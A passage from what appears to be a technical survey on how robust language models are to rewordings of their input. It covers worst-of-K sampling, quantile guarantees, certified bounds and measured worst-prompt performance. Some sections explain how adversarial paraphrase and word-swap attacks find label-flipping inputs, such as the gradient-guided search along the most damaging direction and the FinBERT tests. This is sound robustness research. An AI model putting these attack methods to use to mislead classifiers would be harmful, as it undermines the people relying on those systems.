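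These figures are for noise on a single token's embedding. With noise on all 100 tokens of a text, the noise has 76,800 dimensions and K = 10 recovers only about 0.6%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, found the same $\sqrt{d}$ factor when they studied how long a perturbation must be to change the predicted label. For linear classifiers, a random perturbation has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case one. They extended the result to classifiers with only slightly curved decision boundaries, and found that it matched real image classifiers well. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise even on an input very close to the boundary.

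They also studied a mixture of the two, in which an attacker finds the worst direction within a random subspace of $r$ dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/r}$ times as long as the true worst case, or about 10 times as long when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. In a linear model, the attacker gains $\sqrt{r}$, compared with $a_K$ for worst-of-K in the same units. Since $a_K$ is about 3.2 for $K = 1000$, a thousand random draws gain about as much as an exact search of 10 or 11 random dimensions.

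### A guarantee that needs no Gaussian

A different result makes no assumption about noise, gradients or smoothness. Rank everything a generator can produce by its loss, and let $p$ be the probability that one draw falls in the worst part of the ranking. Each draw misses that part with probability $1-p$, so K independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^K$, and

$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

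With K = 10, the chance that at least one rewording is among the worst 1% is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% requires K to be at least $\log 0.05/\log 0.99 = 298.1$, which means 299 draws.

| Target | Chance with K = 10 | With K = 100 | With K = 1,000 | Draws for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| Worst 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
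| Worst 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| Worst 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra draws than targeting a smaller fraction of the worst rewordings. As Paradžik (2026) points out, 66 draws are enough to be 99.9% confident of including at least one of the worst 10% of rewordings, while making that fraction ten times smaller takes about ten times as many draws.

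Engineers have long used this rule. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, state it for testing a controller under random conditions. After 299 random trials, one can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all conditions give a value worse than the worst one observed. The nuclear industry calls the rule Wilks' formula, and Porter, in *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, attributes its popularity there to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

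For rewordings, the result holds as long as the draws are independent and come from the same generator. Filtering is fine, because discarding bad candidates and drawing again still gives independent draws from the candidates that pass. Asking a paraphrasing model for ten rewordings in a single reply breaks the assumption, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Separate calls can return the same wording and still be independent, but repeats mean that the generator concentrates on a few wordings, so its worst 1% covers less of the language than a reader might suppose.

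Testers also have to fix the model before drawing rewordings. Alamo and colleagues require fresh samples each time the design changes, so a developer who has trained on 299 rewordings needs new ones for the test. The 95% confidence applies to each text separately, so 299 draws per text would be expected to miss the worst 1% on about 50 texts in a test set of 1,000. Alamo and colleagues handle many designs at once by dividing the allowed failure probability among them, and the same correction works for texts. A tester needs 986 draws per text to hit the worst 1% on all 1,000 texts with 95% confidence.

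If the worst candidate may turn out to be invalid, the second-worst should also lie in the target. For a target of the worst 10%, Paradžik's table lists 46 draws instead of 29 in this case, and 61 if the two worst candidates may be invalid.

The guarantee concerns rank, so it doesn't limit how much worse the remaining 1% can be. With at most 10% of the words replaced, an average IMDB review has about $10^{37}$ versions, and the worst 1% contains $10^{35}$ of them. Random sampling is also a poor way to find the single worst wording. The cafe sentence has 1,296 versions, and you would need 3,881 uniform draws to have a 95% chance of drawing the worst one. Scoring every version once would take about a third as many evaluations.

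### What carries over to rewordings

The quantile result applies unchanged to discrete rewordings, but the gradient-norm result does not, because the MaxUp theorem relies on steps that are small and equally likely in every direction.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's internal representation of it by a large amount. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) used the same first-order expansion to compare pairs of prompts with the same meaning. It bounded the difference in the log probability of the right answer by the gradient's length times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two prompts. In Llama3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, that distance grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. Some of the growth may only reflect longer vectors in later layers, but 70 is hard to call a small step. The bound is also approximate,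 because it leaves out the higher-order terms.

Some evidence still supports the first-order picture. Liu and Chu's bound correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, and making the two representations identical at one layer consistently reduced that sensitivity. But most of this evidence comes from changing the template around a question rather than rewording the question.

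Rewordings also favour some directions. Let $v$ be the change that a random rewording makes to the embeddings, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (this makes sense for word swaps, less so for paraphrases that change the number of tokens). If the loss is roughly linear over these changes and $g \cdot v$ is roughly normal, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i L(x_i)\Big] \approx L(x) + g\cdot\mu + a_K\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma\, g}$$

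The square root is the slope along the directions in which the generator moves. A model can have a steep gradient in a direction that no synonym in the table follows, and worst-of-K will then find very little. The term $g\cdot\mu$ also matters because random rewordings often hurt on average, as typos do. Averaging over them therefore does not cancel the slope completely, so random augmentation on text can reduce sensitivity in a way that averaging over centred noise cannot.

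The same approximation can be written without embeddings. The expected worst loss is approximately the mean loss over the generator's rewordings plus $a_K$ times the standard deviation of those losses. In the earlier cafe example, the four candidates had a mean loss of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the formula gives 0.50, while the actual worst loss was 0.60. So for text, the "local sensitivity" that worst-of-K measures is mostly the spread of the losses.

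This works best when many edits each contribute a little. Suppose a review has 97 replaceable words, the IMDB average, with one synonym each, and each choice between a word and its synonym raises or lowers the loss by one unit, regardless of the other words. The loss of a uniformly random version then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{97}$, or about 9.8 units, while the worst version is 97 units above the average. The worst of 10 draws recovers about 16% of that rise, and the worst of 1,000 about 33%. The number of independent edits replaces the dimension here, and the shortfall is smaller than in 768 dimensions but still large.

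The normal approximation fails if the damage depends on a few words. When one particular swap does all the harm, ten uniform draws will almost certainly include it. When the harm requires six swaps together, each draw has a 1/64 chance of including them all, and at least one of ten draws will do so about 15% of the time. With twenty swaps, the chance is about one in a million per draw. How the worst damage grows with K then depends on how rare the harmful combinations are, so real models need not follow the normal curve.

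For any distribution of losses with a finite standard deviation, the expected worst loss among K independent draws is at most $(K-1)/\sqrt{2K-1}$ standard deviations above the mean. At K = 10 this bound is 2.1, not far from the 1.54 expected for a normal distribution. At K = 1,000 the bound is 22.3 while the normal value is only 3.24, so extrapolating from a few draws to a large search is risky.

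### What MaxUp achieved in experiments

Gong and colleagues designed MaxUp to improve accuracy on clean data, not as a defence. They describe it as a "lightweight" variant of adversarial training, and argue that stronger searches during training improve robustness but reduce clean accuracy.

For the ImageNet experiments they used K = 4 with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the labels to match. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 78.9% on one standard network (ResNet-50) and from 85.57% to 85.80% on the strongest one they tried. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, they blanked out random patches and varied K:

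| K | Accuracy, smaller network (ResNet-110) | Accuracy, larger network (WideResNet) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.64% | 81.59% |
| 4 | 75.26% | 81.82% |
| 10 | 75.19% | 82.48% |
| 20 | 74.37% | 82.43% |

In the Gaussian theory, the weight on the gradient norm grows with K, from 1.03 at K = 4 to 1.87 at K = 20. Accuracy does not keep increasing with K, and on the smaller network K = 20 loses more than half of the gain. Gong and colleagues suggest a larger K for larger models.

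Their language experiments trained a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer, on two small text datasets. The perturbation set the embeddings of randomly chosen words to zero rather than rewording the text, and training used the worse of two such copies. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, fell from 55.01 to 54.27 on Penn Treebank and from 61.34 to 60.19 on WikiText-2. The baseline already used a form of adversarial training, and the improvement over it was 1% to 2%. This is evidence that selecting the worse copy can help a language model, but not that it makes the model robust to rewording.

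The only experiment on robustness, which added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, was also the closest to the theorem's assumptions. The classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, so one can certify, with high probability, that no perturbation up to a given length changes the answer. At a length of 0.25, 74% of images were certified after training with either MaxUp or a gradient attack, compared with 60% after training on ordinary noisy copies. At 2.75, the figures were 15% for MaxUp, 12% for the gradient attack and 4% for ordinary noisy copies. Gong and colleagues think MaxUp did well here because it trains on the same kind of noise that the certificate uses.

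The image-accuracy experiments directly compared the worst of K copies with one random copy per image, not with an average over K copies. The theory gives a reason to expect the maximum to do better than the average, but the experiments do not show how much of the gains came from selecting the worst copy and how much from drawing more copies.

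## What an unsuccessful search of K rewordings shows

When worst-of-K finds a valid rewording that changes a right answer to a wrong one, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on it, regardless of how the search found it. But if the model gets all K rewordings right, the tester learns only about those K. Other rewordings could still cause errors, as in the cafe example, where worst-of-4 missed the error.

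If the rewordings are drawn independently, the quantile formula also gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence, on how often the model errs on the generator's rewordings. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the same reasoning across texts. If a search flips none of $n$ randomly chosen texts, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ it would flip at most a share $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ of all texts of that kind. For 190 texts and 95% confidence, that is 1.6%. Both bounds apply only to the search that was run, and a different generator might find more errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore ask testers to report the search procedure along with a failed search.

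Any claim about untried rewordings requires an extra argument. A tester might show that the candidates lie so close together that no untried rewording can be much worse than the nearest candidate, or compute a bound for the whole perturbation set.

### How far a paraphrase can push the score

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measure how "close together" two texts are in meaning using their reference model, a second embedding model. The attacker may use any paraphrase whose reference embedding is within a distance $\eta$, the budget, of the original's. (The reference model's embeddings have length one, so a budget of 0.5 means a cosine similarity of at least 0.875.) The model under attack computes its own embedding of the paraphrase. Its last step, the readout, computes a score from that embedding, and the sign of the score decides between two classes. The attacker wants to push the score past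 zero without exceeding the budget.

The continuous approximation treats rewording as movement along $q$ directions around the original text. Moving along a direction shifts the reference model's embedding, which the attacker's budget limits, and changes the score. The square root of the readout sensitivity is the most that the score can change per unit of budget.

In symbols, let $u$ be a step along the $q$ directions. The matrices $J_M$ and $J_P$ hold the rates at which the embeddings of the attacked model and the reference model change along them. For a small step, the squared distance in the reference model is $u^\top B u$ with $B = J_P^\top J_P$, and the score changes by $w^\top J_M u$, where $w$ is the readout's weight vector, scaled to length one. The readout sensitivity is

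$$\Sigma_w = w^\top J_M B^{-1} J_M^\top w$$

and the largest change in score within the budget is $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$. If the original's score is a distance $\gamma$ from zero, this linear model predicts that a flip exists exactly when $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w} > \gamma$.

Suppose there are two directions, tone and word order. A unit step in either moves the reference embedding by one unit, and the two movements are at right angles. The score changes by 3 per unit of tone and 4 per unit of word order. Then $\Sigma_w = 9 + 16 = 25$, and a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker change the score by up to $0.2 \times \sqrt{25} = 1.0$. The attacker can therefore flip a text with a score of 0.9 but not one with a score of 1.1.

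Now suppose the reference embedding moves only half a unit per unit of word order. The attacker can then change word order twice as much for the same movement in the reference embedding, so $\Sigma_w$ rises to 9 + 64 = 73 and the largest change to about 1.7. The most damaging paraphrases are those that barely move the reference embedding but strongly affect the attacked model.

### When K candidates are enough

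A real search has no access to every point within the budget, only to K candidates at points $u_1, \dots, u_K$. The candidates form a $\delta$-cover if every point within distance $\eta-\delta$ of the original has a candidate within $\delta$ of it, with all distances measured by the reference model. Let $D$ be the largest push towards zero that any candidate within the budget achieves. Under this covering condition, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove for the linear model that

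$$(\eta - 2\delta)\sqrt{\Sigma_w} \;\le\; D \;\le\; \eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$$

The proof starts from the best point at distance $\eta-\delta$, which pushes the score by $(\eta-\delta)\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$. Some candidate lies within $\delta$ of that point, so it is within the budget, and its push is smaller by at most $\delta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$.

With a cover, we can infer something about untried wordings from a failed search. In the example with $\Sigma_w = 25$, a budget of 0.2 and $\delta = 0.02$, the best candidate pushes the score by at least 0.8 and at most 1.0. If the original's score is 0.9 and no candidate flips it, the model is robust up to a budget of 0.16, but a paraphrase at distance 0.2 could still flip the score.

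The trouble is how many candidates a cover needs. Each one covers a ball of radius $\delta$, and the ball to be covered has $((\eta-\delta)/\delta)^q$ times that volume, so K must be at least that large:

| Directions $q$ | Candidates to guarantee 50% of the worst push ($\delta = \eta/4$) | To guarantee 80% ($\delta = \eta/10$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
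| 32 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10³⁰ |

Every extra direction multiplies the number of candidates needed by 3 or by 9. Random sampling needs even more, because some candidates land close together. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that on the order of $\delta^{-q}\log(1/\delta)$ random candidates are enough to form a cover with high probability, if the sampling distribution has some minimum density everywhere within the budget.

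Worst-of-K on text does not meet that condition, so, as they point out, the random-sampling result does not apply to discrete paraphrase samplers. A text generator produces only separate points, which have no volume, so its distribution has no density. The result does apply to random noise on embeddings. For real paraphrases, a tester would have to check that the candidates form a cover. If the generator never produces a certain kind of wording, drawing more samples will not add it.

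An attacker who has the model's weights can avoid the exponential growth. The linear model gives the direction in which the score moves most per unit of budget, and the attacker needs to try only candidates along it. In the example, this direction is a 3:4 mix of tone and word order. Five candidates along it, at distances 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18, guarantee a push of 0.9, however many other directions there are. If the model really were linear, the furthest candidate alone would be enough. The attacker still needs a real sentence close to that direction, which is roughly what gradient-guided attacks try to find by swapping words. The direction is also specific to one readout, so the attacker has to recompute it if the developer retrains the last layer.

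### The test on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a version of BERT that labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral. They used Sentence-BERT, a model built for comparing the meaning of sentences, as the reference. They sampled 200 sentences on which all human annotators had agreed and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly, so that any flip would be a new error. Because there were three classes instead of two, they used the gap between the right label's score and the higher of the other two scores.

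The paraphrases came from an attack that Can Türetken and Leippold had developed for financial sentiment models. It supplied up to 40 paraphrases per sentence, and a median of 35 remained after near-duplicates and paraphrases too far from the original were removed. This gave usable sets for 185 sentences. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari drew K paraphrases at random from each set and checked whether any flipped the label. At the largest budgets, the linear model predicted that the share of sentences flipped would be 0.97, but the observed share was about 0.11 with K = 4, 0.31 with K = 25 and 0.39 with every available paraphrase.

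Poor coverage explains part of the difference between 0.39 and 0.97, but the difference is not simply the share of sentences where FinBERT is fragile and the search missed it. Along the direction that matters, the widest stretch without a candidate typically took up the whole range at budgets below about 0.35, and about 83% of it at larger ones. More paraphrases would not easily have fixed this, because each paraphrase defines its own direction in this version of the model. A sentence with 35 paraphrases therefore has 35 directions, with one candidate on each.

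But the linear model also predicts too many flips. In a separate check that blended tokens continuously, the score followed the linear prediction up to a distance of about 0.03 and then levelled off. The closest real paraphrases were at about 0.25, roughly eight times as far away. Every sentence that flipped needed a larger budget than the linear model had predicted. The model also assumes the attacker can use weighted mixtures of paraphrases, most of which don't correspond to any possible sentence. The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from flips the search missed and how much from flips the linear model wrongly predicted.

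The gap is harder still to interpret because the paper also reports a much higher count of flipped sentences. When Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compared predicted with actual flip distances, they counted 184 of the 185 sentences as flipped, whereas 0.39 corresponds to about 72. The higher count uses a different definition, which includes a change to any other label at any distance, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two. If 184 is the better count, the full set of paraphrases flipped almost every sentence and the prediction of 0.97 was about right. The choice of count affects the size of the shortfall but not the increase with K.

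The theory did better at ranking sentences. The predicted flip distance, $\gamma/\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$, had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual one. When one sentence flipped within the median budget and another did not, the prediction correctly identified the more fragile one 91% of the time. A tester could use this to decide which texts to give more draws. However, the predictions and the flips came from the same paraphrases, so the predictions were not quite forecasts.

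### Certified bounds on every combination

Certified bounds avoid the sampling problem because they are computed without trying individual rewordings. Jia and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, a method called interval bound propagation. Suppose a word and its two synonyms have the embeddings (1, 0), (2, 3) and (1.5, 1). The first coordinate lies between 1 and 2, and the second between 0 and 3. If the next layer computes twice the first minus the second, the result must lie between 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on the loss.

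The calculation takes about as long as two forward passes, according to *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), which developed the same idea in parallel. The number of combinations doesn't affect the time. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds. A genetic attack, a query-guided search that repeatedly alters and recombines its candidates, took over three hours on the same reviews.

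The drawback is that the bounds are loose. The three words in the example give 2, 1 and 2, a range of 1, but the box gives a range of 5 because it also contains points such as (1, 3) that belong to no word. Later layers can amplify the excess. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) argues that boxes are unnecessarily large and instead uses the convex hull of the synonyms, which here is the triangle with the three words at its corners. The layer's output stays between 1 and 2 over that triangle.

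Jia and colleagues got useful bounds by training for them. Their objective mixes the ordinary loss with the upper limit on the loss, and the boxes grow from single points to full size during training. The network also learns to rearrange the embeddings so that synonyms fit into small boxes. Without that step, certified accuracy on their development set never exceeded 52.2%. For a convolutional network on IMDB reviews, the results in percent were:

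| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Random augmentation, four copies per review | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Certified training | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The paper's main comparison of 75%, 35% and 8% uses the attack column, so each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The certificates give lower bounds. The certified model's robust accuracy on these reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, but for the model with random augmentation it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. On nearly all the reviews where the attack failed against the augmented model, the certificate failed too, so we can't tell whether the model is robust on them.

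Certified training lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long.

Random augmentation came much closer to certified training on SNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. There, the attacker could change only one short sentence. With an attention-based model, accuracy under attack was 70.8% after augmentation and 73.7% after certified training, against 40.3% after normal training. A few random copies represent a small perturbation set far better than a huge one. The errors on IMDB fit this explanation. Augmentation did not prevent errors that required many simultaneous swaps, but certified training nearly eliminated them, and the genetic attack either broke the certified model by changing a couple of words or failed.

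A much simpler guarantee would be to give a word and its synonyms the same embedding, so that no swap could change the model's output. But synonyms have synonyms of their own, and Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would end up sharing one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Certificates for transformers

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable result, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words, widens the intervals further because it multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers and makes every position depend on every other.

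Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for this design. They measured how far the embedding of one word could move with the answer guaranteed to stay the same. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that really did change the answer. Averages for small transformers on ten Yelp reviews were:

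| Layers | Distance certified by intervals | Distance certified by Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each added layer shrank the interval certificate by a factor of 300 or more, although the models did not become more fragile. Shi and colleagues did better by bounding each number between two linear functions of the input instead of two constants, which keeps track of how quantities vary together. (If $a$ lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic puts $a - a$ between −1 and 1, while linear functions cancel to 0.) At three layers, their certificate still covered only about 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. They left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly.

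Progress since then has been slow. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write that the field "still remains at a very early stage". Their method tightens the bounds on the products inside attention, and on six-layer models it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by the method of Shi and colleagues. These distances still apply to changes in only one word at a time, in models with at most six layers.

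Other work has improved the bounds for older designs. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits the model's gradient throughout the permitted region, whereas the MaxUp theorem uses the gradient at one point, and reports 84.3% certified robust accuracy on IMDB. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) also limit the curvature, for convolutional and recurrent networks, and report 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset. However, their results tables give accuracy under attack, though they call it certified. Like the result of any other search, this is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

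For models without special training, the gap between the accuracy a certificate guarantees and the accuracy measured under attack can be large. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, on synonym swaps. Three normally trained copies were right on 85% to 88.5% of unchanged documents. A genetic attack reduced their accuracy to between 50.5% and 53.5%, and the certificates guaranteed 0%, so each copy's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to its accuracy under attack. After certified training, some models gave nearly the same answer to every document, which no rewording can change, and were right only about 52% of the time.

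For large language models, researchers have mostly changed what they certify. Randomised smoothing replaces the model with a majority vote over many random rewordings of the input. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, keep $s$ randomly chosen words out of $n$, mask the others, refill the gaps with similar words and have the model classify the result. They repeat this many times, discard rewordings whose meaning is out of line with the rest, and take the vote. If an attacker changes $d$ words, the chance that at least one changed word is among those kept is

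$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

When none is kept, the masked sentence is the same as before, so the attacker can shift each label's share of the vote by at most $\Delta$. With 20 words, 5 of them kept, and two possible labels, one changed word gives $\Delta = 0.25$, and a vote of more than 75% for the right label is safe against any single change. Two changed words require about 95%, and three are beyond any certificate. (Wang and colleagues relax these requirements with a factor between 0 and 1 for how reliably refilling restores the meaning. Their algorithm takes this factor as an input, so the guarantee depends on getting it right.)

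Random rewordings can therefore certify a vote among them, even though they prove little about a model when a tester keeps only the worst one. The certificate covers the voting system, not the model inside it, and holds only at a chosen confidence level because the vote shares are estimates. Each answer also requires many forward passes, and accuracy may fall. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, an earlier smoothing method, had to drop from 96% to 82% accuracy on unchanged text to gain some robustness. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

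*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses a guarantee against random changes to a prompt, which is weaker than a guarantee against the worst change. Even so, the base models could be certified only on certain tasks and to a limited extent.

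## How measured worst-case performance falls as K grows

For models too large to certify, a tester can still draw more rewordings and see how the worst score changes. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, did this for seven chat models of the time. They took varied user requests from a small benchmark, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected the paraphrases by hand. With the original, each request had eleven wordings. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the model's answer with one of its own and estimated the probability that the model's answer was better. This win rate is the score, so 50 means a tie and the worst wording is the one with the lowest score. For Llama-2-70B-chat the results were:

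| Wordings | Average worst score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | |
| 2 | 21.01 | −28% |
| 4 | 15.40 | −27% |
| 8 | 11.19 | −27% |
| 10 | 9.93 | −11% |
| 11 | 9.38 | −5.5% |

Each figure is an average over all subsets of K wordings. For the second row, Cao and colleagues took the lower score in each of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven wordings, averaged these scores, and then averaged over requests. There are eleven subsets of ten wordings and only one of eleven. If the wordings were independent draws from one generator, each average would be an unbiased estimate of the expected worst score among K fresh draws. The wordings don't quite meet this condition, because one is the original and the instructions to GPT-4 encouraged variety.

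Each doubling from one wording to eight lowered the worst-case score by 27% or 28%, with no sign of slowing. A score that falls by a constant fraction per doubling looks flat on an ordinary graph after a while. Cao and colleagues write that the curve "levels off", and they settled on ten paraphrases partly for that reason. The drops do shrink in absolute terms, from 8.17 points for the second wording to 0.55 for the eleventh, but the eleventh still removes 5.5% of the 9.93 points that remained. Eleven wordings are enough to show that the worst score is low, but too few to show where it would end up.

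The normal approximation from the MaxUp section fits these scores poorly. Subtracting $a_K$ standard deviations (15.61 points each) from the mean predicts a worst score of 13.1 with four wordings and 5.1 with ten, well below the measured 15.40 and 9.93. This is probably because a win rate cannot go below zero, so the low scores bunch up.

Cao and colleagues also looked for a way to identify the worst wording without running the model on every wording, and found none. The three Llama models had the same worst wording on only 2% of requests. Neither a prompt's perplexity nor the model's internal representation of it reliably identified the worst wording. When Llama-2-70B-chat was shown its best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would get the better answer, it chose correctly 59% of the time. They also tried averaging the model's next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings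 and generating one answer from the average. That answer scored 31.36, slightly above the model's mean for single wordings, but took several times as much computation. The same method left Llama-2-13B-chat below its mean.

### Newer results on consistency

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* used 34 models and about 265,000 paraphrases, five for each question. Scores fell, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. One wording may therefore be enough to tell which model is better, but its score will tend to overstate how well the models perform.

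Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measured how much accuracy varies across wordings instead of recording the worst. Choi tested each multiple-choice question in three wordings, the original and two paraphrases, with the answer options in eight different orders for each wording. For each question, Choi computed each wording's accuracy over the eight orders, then took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The published score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation over all questions, so one extra point means half the spread.

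Converted back to percentage points, the average spread for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 2.8 on mathematics and 9.3 on general knowledge, compared with 26 and 22 for Llama-3.1-8B. These numbers overstate the spread on ordinary questions, because Choi kept only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B got all eight orders right for one or two of the three wordings. This selection inflates Llama-3.1-8B's spread the most. A model with a small spread can also be inaccurate. Mistral-7B had a smaller spread than Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, but it answered only 34% of those questions correctly, compared with 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

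The best models of late 2026 are far more accurate and still lose ground when they have to be right every time. From the six runs of each of their 544 easy questions, Kelly and colleagues estimated four quantities, here in percent:

| Model | One run right | At least one of four runs right | All four runs right | All four runs right on all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
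| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single run but average only 86% in the last column, which requires sixteen right answers in a row. Small differences in single-run accuracy become large differences in that column. Settings also affect the last column more. Running GPT-6.2 Astra at low reasoning effort lowered its single-run accuracy by 3 points and its last-column score by 18 points.

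The variants are not strict paraphrases, so this test measures more than the effect of rewording. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. More than half of the question families include an image, and misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% by the strictest measure.

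### Wording or luck

A language model usually samples its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes, so it can fail on a wording that it normally gets right. The worst of K answers can therefore reflect unlucky sampling as well as a bad wording. This does not happen when the score is the loss on the correct label, which involves no random choice. It also does not happen when the model always outputs its most probable token, as in *On Robustness and Reliability*, so differences in performance between paraphrases there must come from the wording.

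Otherwise the tester has to run each wording several times. In Kelly and colleagues' results, the gap between the second and third columns is the share of questions on which four runs give both right and wrong answers. This share is 0.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so its failures are almost all repeatable, and about 25% for GPT-6 Luna, a small, fast model. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions it failed in only some.

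For the top five models, requiring four correct runs on the same question instead of one lowers average accuracy from 96.9% to 95.5%. Requiring four correct runs on each of the four variants lowers it to 85.8%, but that takes four times as many runs. One run on each variant is a fairer comparison because it keeps the total at four. If failures on the four variants were independent, a model with 96.9% accuracy would get all four right 88% of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one variant only weakly predicts failing another, so the true rate is probably a little higher than 88%. Four runs would then expose a failure in roughly 10% of families when the question changes each time, compared with 4.5% when it stays the same.

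For the same number of runs, trying new wordings is on average at least as likely to find a failure as repeating one wording. Let $r$ be the probability that the model fails on a particular wording. The probability of finding no failure is $\mathbb{E}[(1-r)^M]$ for $M$ runs of one random wording, and $(\mathbb{E}[1-r])^M$ for one run each of $M$ separate random wordings. The first is never smaller, by Jensen's inequality. If the model always fails on half the wordings and never on the rest, four runs of one wording find a failure 50% of the time, while one run each of four wordings finds one 94% of the time. If the model instead fails at random half the time on every wording, both methods find a failure 94% of the time.

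### Why the curves have long tails

If every input were equally likely to fail under a random rewording, the share of inputs that the model gets right on all K rewordings would fall exponentially as K grows. The measured curves fall much more slowly because some inputs are more likely to fail than others. The most fragile inputs tend to fail early, so later rewordings mostly test inputs that are less likely to fail.

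Let $p$ be the probability that one try on a given input makes the model fail. A try can be a new wording, a new run of an old wording, or both, so the number of independent tries is written $N$ here instead of K. The input is still unbroken after $N$ tries with probability $(1-p)^N$. Now suppose that $p$ varies across inputs according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. (This $a$ has nothing to do with $a_K$.) The share of inputs still unbroken is the average

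$$S(N)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,\frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}\,dp=\frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,b)}$$

where $B(a,b)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The factor $(1-p)^N$ only raises the exponent of $1-p$, which is why the integral is another Beta constant with $b+N$ in place of $b$. Since $B(a,b)=\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)/\Gamma(a+b)$, where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions,

$$S(N)=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(a+b+N)}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

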